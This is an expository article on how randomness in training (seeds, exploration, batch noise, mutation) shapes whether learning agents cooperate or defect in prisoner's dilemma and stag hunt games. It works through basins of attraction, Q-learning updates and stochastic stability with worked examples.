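# Randomness in training and the emergence of cooperation among learning agents

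## Why can the same agents cooperate in one training run and defect in the next?

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that adapt to one another, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Much of the research uses small games in which every player does well if all cooperate, but each has some reason not to. A recurring result is that identical agents, playing the same game with the same learning algorithm, can cooperate at the end of one run (one complete training process) but defect at the end of the next.

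Two such runs differ in their seed, the number that fixes all of a run's random draws. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) started pairs of learners from 250 randomly drawn sets of starting values in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and removed every other source of chance. At the best settings they found, 40–50% of the starts led to robust mutual cooperation. The others ended in permanent defection or in fragile cooperation that a single mistake destroys. So with the same payoffs and settings, one pair can end up cooperating permanently while another ends up defecting. Each pair has settled into a regime, a lasting pattern of behaviour.

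### The games and their equilibria

A social dilemma is a game in which all players gain if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect: temptation, fear or both. With two players and two actions, the game has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. Temptation means a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T > R), and fear means a player loses by cooperating with a defector (P > S).

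In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b is larger than c. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with both temptation and fear, because defecting saves the player c whatever the partner does. The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag does best by joining in, so there is no temptation, but there is still fear because a hunter who goes for the stag alone catches nothing. The table gives a player's own payoffs in the standard examples.

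| Own move, partner's move | Payoff | Donation game | Donation game, b = 4, c = 1 | Easy stag hunt | Risky stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R | b − c | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | S | −c | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | T | b | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Defect, defect | P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own. In one round of the donation game, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 0 to −1. If both cooperate, one who switches to defection raises its payoff from 3 to 4. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In the risky version, a hunter who alone abandons mutual cooperation drops from 4 to 3, and one who alone abandons mutual defection drops from 2 to 0.

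Convergence theorems often guarantee only that agents who start near a stable equilibrium will reach it. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that this leaves open which equilibrium agents reach from an arbitrary start. They ran ordinary policy gradient, which shifts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward, from a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies in a stag hunt. The agents ended up cooperating from 27.0% of those starting points.

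### Basins of attraction

That 27.0% estimates the size of a basin of attraction, the set of all starting points from which noise-free learning leads to a given equilibrium. One can work out the basins by hand for the two standard stag hunts.

Imagine a large population whose members meet at random, play one round, and now and then copy somebody who earns more. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, call this imitation learning and contrast it with reinforcement learning, where individuals learn from the consequences of their own actions. The usual model of copying is the replicator equation, which Cressman and Tao (2014), in *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, rank as the first and most important dynamics in evolutionary game theory. The "evolution" in question need not be biological; the Stanford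 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) includes cultural change under the word. With x for the share of cooperators, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

and the share of cooperators grows whenever they earn more than defectors.

In the easy stag hunt, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 8x on average, while a defector earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x. Cooperators therefore earn more when x > 1/7. In the risky stag hunt, cooperators earn 4x and defectors earn 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, so cooperators earn more only when x > 2/3. If the initial share of cooperators varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across seeds, the easy game ends in full cooperation in 6/7 of runs and the risky game in 1/3. In the donation game, cooperators earn 4x − 1 and defectors earn 4x, so every mixed population ends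 in defection regardless of the seed.

The general break-even share is (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)], so lowering S, the payoff for hunting the stag alone, raises it. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) similarly proves that policy-gradient learners starting from random policies very rarely find the cooperative equilibrium when S is low. For the paper's example payoffs R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, the formula gives a break-even share of 1/2 at S = 0 and 10/11 at S = −9.

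The figures 6/7 and 1/3 depend heavily on the uniform draw, though. If each of a hundred members chooses its first strategy by tossing a fair coin, the starting share will almost always fall between 0.35 and 0.65. The easy game then practically always ends in cooperation and the risky one in defection, so the seed rarely changes the outcome, even though the basins are the same.

They also assume a single population with a single x, whereas two individual learners each have their own starting probability of cooperating. If both probabilities are drawn uniformly in the risky stag hunt, both are above 2/3 in 1/9 of runs, which leads to cooperation, and both are below 2/3 in 4/9 of runs, which leads to defection. In the remaining 4/9, the learners move in opposite directions and the result depends on which crosses 2/3 first, so the share of runs that end in cooperation could be anywhere from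 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the learning rule. The rule can matter far more in other games. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* notes that in extreme cases a basin is arbitrarily small under one rule and arbitrarily large under another.

With more than two strategies, the basins of attraction depend on what agents earn while they are still exploring, as well as on the payoffs at the equilibria. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a stag hunt on a grid in which the stag runs away from the agents. They never learned to hunt it, because random exploration seldom put both of them on the stag at the same moment.

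### What repetition adds

One round of the donation game gives the seed nothing to decide. Repeated play does, because a player can now make its move depend on what happened before. Agents that remember only the last round have four situations to respond to, and four strategies matter most:

| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
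|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect, defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on the discount factor γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a learner gives to reward one step later. If both players use grim trigger in the standard donation game, continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ) to each player. Defecting brings 4 once and 0 in every later round, so cooperation is worth more when γ > 1/4.

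Win-stay lose-shift punishes for one round only. The defector collects 4, then 0 while both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 3 + 3γ, which is more than 4 when γ > 1/3. For donation games in general, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives that grim trigger requires γ > c/b and win-stay lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c), so the milder punishment needs more patient players. For other prisoner's dilemmas, *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the grim-trigger condition as γ > (T − R)/(T − P). These conditions hold when exploration is rare.

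Both players always defecting remains an equilibrium at any γ, since cooperating with a permanent defector only lowers a player's own payoff. A repeated donation game with patient players therefore has several equilibria with very different payoffs, like the stag hunt.

Tit-for-tat, the most famous strategy of the four, is not one of them. After a one-sided defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. The player due to retaliate gets 4, −1, 4, −1, … by doing so. Cooperating instead would give that player 3 in every round, which is worth more whenever γ > 1/4. When γ < 1/4, defecting in every round is better than retaliating. Some classical definitions of equilibrium allow this, because two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never reach this situation. Learners that explore do reach it, so their strategy has to be the best reply after each of the four possible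 outcomes of the last round.

The two cooperative equilibria also differ in what happens after a mistake. If one of two win-stay lose-shift players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players keep defecting until both cooperate by mistake in the same round. The cooperation in the opening example is brittle for this reason, and Barfuss and Meylahn therefore count only win-stay lose-shift as robust.

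### How a Q-learner updates

Copying requires others to copy. Two agents on their own have to learn from their own rewards, and most of the experiments on such pairs use Q-learning or a close relative. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each situation s and action a. Each estimate stands for the discounted reward to come if the agent takes a in s and the highest-valued action from then on. After every round the agent corrects one entry:

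Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action in that situation. The learning rate α sets how far one update moves the estimate. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it plays the action with the highest estimate. If there are two actions, it therefore plays the lower-valued one with probability ε/2.

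Suppose a learner in the standard donation game, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, is partway through training and its last round was mutual cooperation. It estimates the value of cooperating at 20 and of defecting at 19.5, so it cooperates. If its partner also cooperates, the learner gets a reward of 3 and returns to the same state. The bracketed term is 3 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 1, so the estimate for cooperating rises by 0.1 × 1 to 20.1.

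Suppose instead that the partner explores and defects. The reward is −1, and the learner lands in a situation whose best estimate is, say, 14. Now the bracket is −1 + 0.9 × 14 − 20 = −8.4, and the estimate falls to 19.16. That is below 19.5, so one random draw has changed the learner's strategy, and its preferred move after mutual cooperation is now to defect. With ε = 0.1, the partner explores and defects about once in twenty rounds.

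The starting estimates can have as much influence, even without noise. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) analysed self-play, in which an agent learns against copies of itself or partners that learn alongside it. The two players in their analysis share one table of estimates. They proved that two pure defectors that never explore end up playing win-stay lose-shift if their starting estimates are optimistic enough, within certain bounds.

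Suppose, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 as before, that the agents initially value defecting at 8 and cooperating at 5 after mutual defection, and defecting at 21 and cooperating at 20 after mutual cooperation. They start out defecting in every situation. Each round of mutual defection gives a reward of 0 and lowers the value of defecting after mutual defection by 1%, so after 47 rounds it has fallen from 8 to below 5. The agents then cooperate once. They defect in the next round, which lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation from 21 to below 20, and they cooperate in every round from round 50 onward.

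If one starting number, the 5, is changed to −1, the value of defecting falls towards 0 but never gets as low as −1, so the agents defect forever. When the starting table is drawn at random, the seed determines which of these two outcomes follows.

The same dependence appears in larger groups. *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (2019) examines populations of Q-learners. In one set of initial conditions, the outcome depends only on the initial fraction of cooperators. Cooperation takes over if that fraction is above a critical value, and defection takes over if it is below.

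### Where chance enters

In both kinds of adaptation, the seed works through a handful of channels.

| Source of chance | What the random draws decide | When they act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | The first strategies in a population, the first Q-values, the first weights of a neural network | Once, before training |
| Mutation or exploration | Which agents try something other than what has worked best so far, and when | Throughout, unless the designer phases it out |
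| Sampled experience | Which moves and rewards happen to go into each update | At every update |
| Choice of partners | Who meets whom, and who copies whom | At every encounter |

The mutation rate is the probability that a member of an evolving population adopts a random strategy instead of copying a successful one. Geng and colleagues treat mutation as the counterpart of exploration in an individual learner, and selection as the counterpart of exploitation. Mutation and exploration both do more than add noise. A partner who explores more behaves differently on average, so the exploration rate can change which equilibria exist.

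The noise from sampled experience is easier to adjust. Many algorithms average over a batch of B interactions before each update, and the random part of the update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves the noise. Geng and colleagues point out that the noise in an evolving population of N members similarly shrinks as 1/√N. Barfuss and Meylahn also mention errors in what agents perceive and random disturbances to their rewards. These are features of the environment and can be present or absent under any training method.

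### Chance at the start and chance that keeps acting

If chance affects only the starting values, each run stays in the basin where it begins. The share of cooperative runs therefore depends only on basin sizes and equals the probability that the initial draw lands in a cooperative basin. Longer training does not change this share.

Randomness that continues during training can move agents out of the basin they started in. When only the starting values were random, Barfuss and Meylahn found robust cooperation of at most 40–50%. When the learners updated on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds of actual play, the share of 1,000 runs in win-stay lose-shift kept rising and passed 80%. Some runs reached always defect or grim trigger first and later left it. Geng and colleagues found similar movement in a stag hunt where every run began in mutual defection. Agents switched to cooperation quickly with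 small batches but kept defecting with large ones.

Agents can also move from defection back to cooperation. In the simulations of *Learned Collusion* (2023), Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 rounds left mutual defection fairly often, but their joint cooperation did not last long either. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports unpredictable, recurring swings between cooperation and defection among Q-learners. These agents had no memory of past rounds, so neither phase can be a reward or a punishment for what the partner did earlier. When agents keep switching like this, the equilibrium a run ends in depends on when it is stopped, so the share of time they spend cooperating is a better measure. In evolutionary models with persistent randomness, agents tend to spend more time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action is the better reply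 to a partner who plays each action half the time.

Some set-ups fall between the two cases. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a single-agent test modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which 30 Q-learning agents started in the same situation with the same artificial memory of having defected. Ten learned to cooperate most of the time, while others learned always to defect. Since the starting conditions were identical, the split must have come from random draws during training. But these agents estimated values by averaging all their experience, so each new round counted for less than the one before, and the effects of early luck persisted. With a constant learning rate, as in the worked update above, the noise never dies away like that.

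The length of training also matters, because escapes from an equilibrium take time. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high cooperation when they updated after every round, and about a hundred thousand when they updated in batches. If such runs end early, many of them will still be near where their starting values put them, and chance during training will seem to have had no effect. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that two learning agents cooperated little in an influential early experiment by Sandholm and Crites because the trials were too short, with too little exploration, for high cooperation to appear.

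## Where does a population settle if its members make rare random mistakes?

A population whose members make occasional random mistakes will eventually leave every equilibrium, but one can predict the share of time it spends in each. The main tool for this is stochastic stability, which economists developed in the early 1990s. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

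Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with introducing the idea in 1990. Foster and Young applied the noise to the population as a whole. Two 1993 papers applied it to individuals' choices instead. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob 1993), strategies gain or lose users according to their current success, while mutations occur in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players know only part of what others have done. They choose the best reply to what they know, but occasionally make a mistake. In both models the noise reduces the number of long-run outcomes, often to one, even in games that have several equilibria without mistakes.

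### Counting errors

A simple version of these models is enough to show the method. Thirty agents play the risky stag hunt, with (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 3, 2). In every round each agent looks at the current share of cooperators and picks the action that earns more against it, which is cooperation if the share is above 2/3 and defection if it is below. With a small probability p, the agent takes the other action by mistake. (If mutants choose uniformly between the two actions, p is half the mutation rate.)

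When the probability of a mistake, p, is zero, a population that fully defects or fully cooperates stays that way forever. When p is positive, the population can get from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it started.

Suppose all 30 agents defect. If one of them cooperates by mistake, it sees 29 defectors and goes back to defecting in the next round. The same happens after five or fifteen mistakes. The share of cooperators reaches 2/3 only if 20 agents err in the same round, which has a probability of order p²⁰. At that share, both actions earn 8/3 on average, and the population can tip into cooperation. Starting from full cooperation, 10 simultaneous errors are enough to bring the share down to 2/3, and their probability is of order p¹⁰.

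In the long run, the population leaves defection as often as it leaves cooperation, so it spends proportionally more time in the state it is less likely to leave in any given round. There are as many ways to pick 10 agents out of 30 as to pick 20, so the ratio of time in defection to time in cooperation is of order p¹⁰/p²⁰ = p⁻¹⁰. At an error rate of 10%, the ratio is several billion to one. As p goes to zero, the share of time in cooperation vanishes, and full defection is the only stochastically stable state.

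In the easy stag hunt, with payoffs (8, 0, 2, 1), the same count gives the opposite result. The break-even share is 1/7, or 4.3 agents out of 30, so the population needs five errors to leave defection and 26 to leave cooperation. This difference favors cooperation by a factor of order p⁻²¹.

### Risk dominance against payoff dominance

The same argument applies to any symmetric two-action game in which each action is the best reply to itself. If the break-even share of cooperators is x*, a population of N agents needs about Nx* errors to leave defection and N(1 − x*) to leave cooperation. Cooperation therefore prevails if x* is below 1/2, meaning that cooperation is risk-dominant (the better reply to a partner who plays each action half the time). In payoffs, the condition is R + S > T + P. Rearranged as R − T > P − S, it means that an agent loses more by defecting alone among cooperators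 than by cooperating alone among defectors.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff than the alternatives do. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant in both stag hunts, but risk-dominant only in the easy one. When the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria differ, rare errors favour the risk-dominant one, however much more everyone would gain from the other. Suppose each agent in the risky stag hunt receives an extra 100 whenever its partner cooperates. Mutual cooperation now gives each agent 104, and mutual defection still gives 2. But R and T have risen by the same amount, so the break-even share is still 2/3 and the population still spends nearly all of its time defecting.

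In repeated games, too, cooperation can be possible but unlikely. In the standard donation game, grim trigger is an equilibrium when γ > 1/4. Suppose each agent chooses between always defect and grim trigger, which starts by cooperating. Then R is 3/(1 − γ), T is 4, P is 0 and S is −1, because a grim-trigger player loses 1 to a permanent defector in the first round and then stops cooperating. Grim trigger is risk-dominant if 3/(1 − γ) − 4 exceeds 1, which requires γ > 2/5 (or γ > 2c/(b + c) for donation games in general). So for discount factors between 0.25 and 0.4, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a population choosing between these two strategies with rare errors would almost always defect.

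These results assume that agents know the makeup of the population and base their choices on expected payoffs. The economist William Sandholm, in his survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), reports that the payoff-dominant equilibrium prevails instead if agents base their choices on the payoffs from a single round of matching.

Suppose the 30 agents pair off at random in each round of the risky stag hunt, and everyone then copies whoever earned most. If all of them start by defecting, two mistaken cooperators who happen to meet earn 4 each. Nobody else can earn more than 3, so everyone copies them. A lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while most of the others earn 4, so nobody copies it. Cooperation breaks down only if every remaining cooperator meets a defector, which takes at least 15 errors. With an error rate of 1%, two mistaken cooperators meet in about one round in 670, so these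 agents would leave defection quickly and then almost never return. The game and the errors are the same as before, but the agents use different information and a different update rule.

### How long the errors take to arrive

Stochastic stability describes shares of time over an unlimited future, so it doesn't tell us how long one would have to wait for a change. The following table gives the average wait, in rounds, until enough agents err at once to bring the population to or past the break-even share. All agents reply to the whole population, as in the first calculation.

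| Game | Agents | Error rate p | Rounds to leave defection | Rounds to leave cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky stag hunt | 6 | 1% | 6.8 million | 685 |
| Risky stag hunt | 30 | 10% | 9 trillion | 2,200 |
| Risky stag hunt | 30 | 1% | 4 × 10³² | 4 trillion |
| Easy stag hunt | 30 | 10% | 6 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Easy stag hunt | 30 | 1% | 86,000 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |

With 30 agents and 1% errors, a population that starts out cooperating in the risky stag hunt has about one chance in four million of leaving cooperation within a million rounds. An experiment of that length would almost certainly make cooperation look stable, even though in theory the population spends almost none of its time cooperating in the long run. When leaving is this rare, the starting values decide the outcome, and the basins of attraction predict it better than the error count does.

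Sandholm's survey reaches much the same conclusion, recommending predictions that depend on history except in applications with very long time horizons. It adds that if the mutation rate falls over time, or the population grows, the share of time the population spends at each equilibrium in the long run may again depend on where it started, in which case errors no longer select a single equilibrium.

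*Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information* (Sandholm, 1999) frames the disagreement as one about which limit to take first. If time goes to infinity while the population stays finite, rare errors eventually select one equilibrium. But if the population becomes large while the time span stays fixed, individual errors average out and the population's behaviour follows an almost deterministic path. Sandholm follows Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan, who argued that the fixed time span suits many economic applications better.

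But the waits in the table vary enormously. Six agents in the risky stag hunt abandon cooperation after several hundred rounds, and 30 agents in the easy one reach cooperation within 86,000 rounds. So the objection is strongest for large populations, very rare errors and break-even shares near the middle, where leaving either equilibrium takes many errors.

The wait can also be short in a large population if each agent interacts with only a few neighbours. Blume notes that Glenn Ellison (1993) compared local and global interaction in two-action coordination games. Sandholm's survey identifies local interaction as the most important setting in which stochastic stability becomes relevant much sooner.

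We can see why by placing the 30 agents in a ring, where each plays the risky stag hunt with its two neighbours. They revise their actions one at a time, in random order, each about once per round. Suppose all of them are cooperating and one defects by mistake. Each of its neighbours now faces one cooperator and one defector. This cooperating share of 1/2 is below the break-even share of 2/3, so a neighbour that revises now will defect. If the mistaken agent revises before either neighbour, it goes back to cooperating and so everyone cooperates again. But with probability 2/3 one of the neighbours revises first and defects. The two adjacent defectors then each have a reason to keep defecting, and defection spreads around the ring in both directions.

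With an error rate of 1%, the 30 agents make 0.3 mistakes per round, and two thirds of these spread. The average wait is therefore about five rounds, compared with four trillion when everyone interacts with everyone. In a larger ring, the wait for the first such mistake would be no longer, since more agents make more mistakes, but defection would take longer to spread all the way round.

Returning to cooperation is far harder. An agent on this ring cooperates only if both of its neighbours do, so at least every second agent, 15 in all, would have to err at about the same time. In the easy stag hunt, cooperation is instead the easier state to reach, because one cooperating neighbour is enough to make it the better reply. A single mistaken cooperator can therefore convert the whole ring.

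An agent with one neighbour of each kind is in the same position as an agent whose partner plays each action half the time, so the risk-dominant action spreads. Local interaction thus answers the objection about waiting times, at least on a ring like this. But when cooperation is payoff-dominant and risky, local interaction does not help cooperation and only makes the population reach defection sooner.

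### When agents err more often in some states than in others

The error count also assumes that agents are equally likely to err in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed how much the result depends on this assumption. Their example is a stag hunt with payoffs (8, 0, 4, 6) and a break-even share of 3/5. With equal error rates, defection prevails. But Bergin and Lipman point out that all agents earn the game's highest payoff when everyone cooperates. If errors represent deliberate experiments, agents would presumably experiment less often there than in mutual defection, where an experiment might lead to something better.

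They therefore set the error rate to p in the basin of defection and to pᵃ in the basin of cooperation, where a is greater than 1. In a large population of N agents, the probability of leaving defection is of order p to the power 0.6N, and the probability of leaving cooperation is of order p to the power 0.4aN. If a is greater than 3/2, leaving cooperation is less likely, and the population spends nearly all of its time cooperating as p goes to zero. Defection still has the larger basin, but errors in the basin of cooperation are so rare that the population hardly ever leaves it.

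For the 30 agents in the risky stag hunt, the tipping point is a = 2. If they err 10% of the time when most defect and 1% of the time when most cooperate, they leave defection about once in nine trillion rounds and cooperation about once in four trillion, according to the table above. Over the long run, they therefore split their time close to evenly between the two. If the error rate under cooperation falls to 0.1%, they spend nearly four billion times as long in cooperation as in defection.

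Bergin and Lipman's general theorem extends this example to any learning process with finitely many states and any model of how mutations affect it that meets a few mild conditions. Every long-run prediction that is possible without mutations is also the limit of the predictions with mutations, for some way of shrinking the mutation rates to zero. In the usual models, the population can therefore spend nearly all of its time in any strict equilibrium (one in which each player has a unique best reply), or divide its time among such equilibria in any proportion, such as 70% in one and 30% in another.

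The idea behind the proof is easiest to follow with two equilibria. If agents never erred in the first but did err everywhere else, the population would eventually enter the first and stay there. The same is true of the second. Between these extremes, the share of time the population spends in each equilibrium changes continuously with the error rates, so every division of time occurs at some setting of the rates, even if all of them must be very small. With more equilibria the proof needs a fixed-point theorem, but the reasoning is similar.

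The theorem depends on letting the error rates shrink at different speeds. If agents always err half as often under cooperation as under defection, leaving cooperation in the risky stag hunt becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times less likely. That factor is fixed, while defection's advantage of p⁻¹⁰ grows without bound as p shrinks, so defection still prevails in the limit. One could take this as a defence of the original results, since they hold for any fixed ratio between the error rates.

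The defence is weaker than it looks, because actual populations have a particular error rate. A 1% error rate can be described as the square of a 10% rate or as a tenth of it, and the population behaves the same under either description. Binmore and Samuelson, whose argument appears in Sandholm's survey, doubt that the limit of vanishing noise is the right thing to study, because the noise in agents' decisions is not negligible where evolutionary models apply.

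Bergin and Lipman objected that one cannot justify any particular choice of error rates without a model of what mutations are and why they occur. They did not claim that every choice is plausible. The main reply has been to derive the errors from payoffs. Under the log-linear rule, which Blume presents alongside the fixed-mistake rule, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the level of noise. Mistakes that lose more payoff are then rarer. Sandholm's survey describes a similar effect when agents respond to randomly disturbed payoffs. In both cases, how easily a population escapes a basin depends on the basin's depth (how unlikely each error is) as well as its width (how many errors the escape takes).

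In the risky stag hunt, an agent that cooperates among 30 defectors gives up 2. If agents revise one at a time, this loss shrinks steadily as others switch to cooperation and reaches zero after 20 switches, so the losses on the way out of defection add up to about 20. On the way out of cooperation, the loss starts at 1 and reaches zero after 10 switches, for a total of about 5. Under the log-linear rule, the population therefore spends roughly exp(15/τ) times as long in full defection as in full cooperation.

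The same holds in any two-action game where payoffs depend on the population share in this way, because P − S and R − T determine both the widths and the depths of the basins. The risk-dominant equilibrium therefore has the wider and deeper basin, so the original result still holds when the probability of an error depends on how much it would reduce the agent's payoff.

Researchers still disagree about whether the payoff lost through a mistake determines how often agents make one. In the risky stag hunt, a mistake loses an agent 1 under cooperation and 2 under defection. If agents make a mistake more often when they lose less by it, errors are more common among cooperators, which favours defection. But cooperators earn 4 and defectors earn 2, so if agents experiment less when they are doing well, as Bergin and Lipman suggest, errors are more common among defectors, which favours cooperation.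 For artificial learners, the answer depends on the algorithm. For instance, a Q-learner with a fixed exploration rate experiments equally often regardless of what it earns or how much payoff it loses by experimenting.

Agents may also experiment less in situations they know well. Bergin and Lipman cite another paper by Blume, *How Noise Matters*, in which the mutation rate for a state falls quickly with the number of earlier visits to it. Several long-run outcomes are then possible again. A population that happens to spend its early rounds in one equilibrium soon stops experimenting there, so the longer it stays, the less likely it is to leave.

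## Does mutation help cooperation evolve?

When mutations are very rare, nearly all members of a population use the same strategy nearly all of the time. At mutation rates of a few percent, several strategies are usually present at once, and what each agent earns depends on the mix. Whether the mix favours cooperators depends mainly on how many strategies are available.

### Two strategies

If agents can only cooperate or defect, the mutation rate cannot change which of the two is more common. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved this for populations in which everyone plays everyone else. In their main example, one agent at a time reconsiders its strategy. With probability u, the mutation rate, it picks a strategy at random. Otherwise it looks at a random other agent and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(own payoff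 − other's payoff))), where β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. In a population of N agents, cooperation is on average more common than defection exactly when

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2)

Neither u nor β appears in this condition. With 30 agents, the standard examples come out as follows.

| Game | R(N − 2) + SN | TN + P(N − 2) | More common on average |
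|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 4, c = 1 | 54 | 120 | Defection |
| Easy stag hunt | 224 | 88 | Cooperation |
| Risky stag hunt | 112 | 146 | Defection |

In the donation game, no benefit or population size can reverse the result, because the left side minus the right side equals −2b − 2c(N − 1), which is always negative. Mutation adds some cooperators, since half of all mutants cooperate. If agents always copy a role model who earns more and never one who earns less, about 5% of a large population cooperates at a mutation rate of 10%, and about 29% at a rate of 50%. The share reaches one half only when every update is random. Slightly more cooperation at a high mutation rate therefore isn't interesting in itself, since random choice alone would produce it.

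The proof pairs each state of the population with its mirror image, for example 10 cooperators out of 30 with 20 out of 30. In the risky stag hunt, cooperators earn 32/29 less than defectors in the first of these states and 2/29 less in the second, which adds up to −34/29. Every other mirror pair gives the same sum. If the sum were zero, the population would gain a cooperator in one state as often as it lost one in the mirror state, so it would spend equal time in both, whatever the mutation rate. Raising R or S increases the sum, which favours cooperation, and raising T or P decreases it, which favours defection.

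In a large population the condition becomes R + S > T + P, which is again risk dominance. The result for vanishing errors therefore extends to errors of any frequency. In small populations the answer can differ slightly, because agents do not play against themselves. With payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (10, 3, 11, 1), cooperation is more common than defection with 19 or more agents and less common with 17 or fewer.

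The theorem requires that the two strategies mutate into each other equally often and that copying depends only on payoff differences. It can fail in the standard Moran process, where an agent reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness (a baseline plus its payoff), unless payoffs affect fitness only weakly. Like stochastic stability, the theorem describes long-run averages, which a population in a stag hunt may take a very long time to reach if mutation is rare.

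### What a third strategy changes

With three strategies, the mutation rate can decide which one is most common. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, worked this out for large populations under weak selection, where payoffs influence copying only slightly. They gave each strategy two scores:

- L measures how well a strategy does in pairwise contests. For each rival, one computes R + S − T − P as if only those two strategies existed, then adds up the results and divides by the number of strategies.
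- H is the strategy's average payoff against an even mix of all strategies, minus the average payoff of the whole mix.

The most common strategy is the one with the highest L + NuH. When mutation is rare, the L term dominates, because each mutant dies out or takes over before the next appears, so at most two strategies are present at a time. When mutation is frequent, all strategies are present in similar numbers, and the H term dominates.

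One of their examples adds loners, who refuse to play, to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (10, 1, 11, 2). Both players get 0 whenever either is a loner. Without loners, defectors are more common at any mutation rate. With loners, cooperators have L = 8/3 and defectors have L = 4/3, because cooperators lose the contest against defectors by 2 but beat loners by 10, while defectors beat loners by only 2. In an even mix, however, defectors earn more than cooperators (13/3 against 11/3), so they have the higher H. The ranking flips at Nu = 2, or about two mutants per generation. In a population of 100, cooperators are therefore the most common type below a mutation rate of 2%, and defectors are the most common above it.

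The same method gives a different result for a repeated donation game in which agents choose between always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat, and each pair plays ten rounds. Always defect falls below a third of the population once b/c exceeds 3.44 if mutation is rare, or 2.83 if it is frequent. Always cooperate never exceeds a third when mutation is rare, but it does when mutation is frequent and b/c is above 4.33. Tit-for-tat overtakes always defect at b/c = 2.33 in both cases. These differences affect the strategies' ranking more than their shares, which all stay close to a third under weak selection.

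When payoffs matter more, the population cycles through the three strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* that finite populations went from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect, even though always defect was the only strict equilibrium.

Suppose thirty agents each play ten rounds of the standard donation game with every other agent, and all of them defect. One or two tit-for-tat mutants earn less than the defectors, but three earn more, because each gets 3 per round from each of the other two and loses only 1 in total to each defector. After tit-for-tat has taken over, an agent who always cooperates earns exactly as much as everyone else. Such agents can therefore multiply by chance, a process biologists call neutral drift. Once at least 21 of a single defector's 29 partners are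 unconditional cooperators, the defector earns more than anyone else, and defection spreads again.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, summarise the 2005 result as showing that the population spends most of its time in the tit-for-tat stage of the cycle if the game is likely enough to continue for many rounds. Neutral drift plays a similar role among larger sets of strategies. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations by García and van Veelen in which indirect invasions through neutral drift accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations larger than 500.

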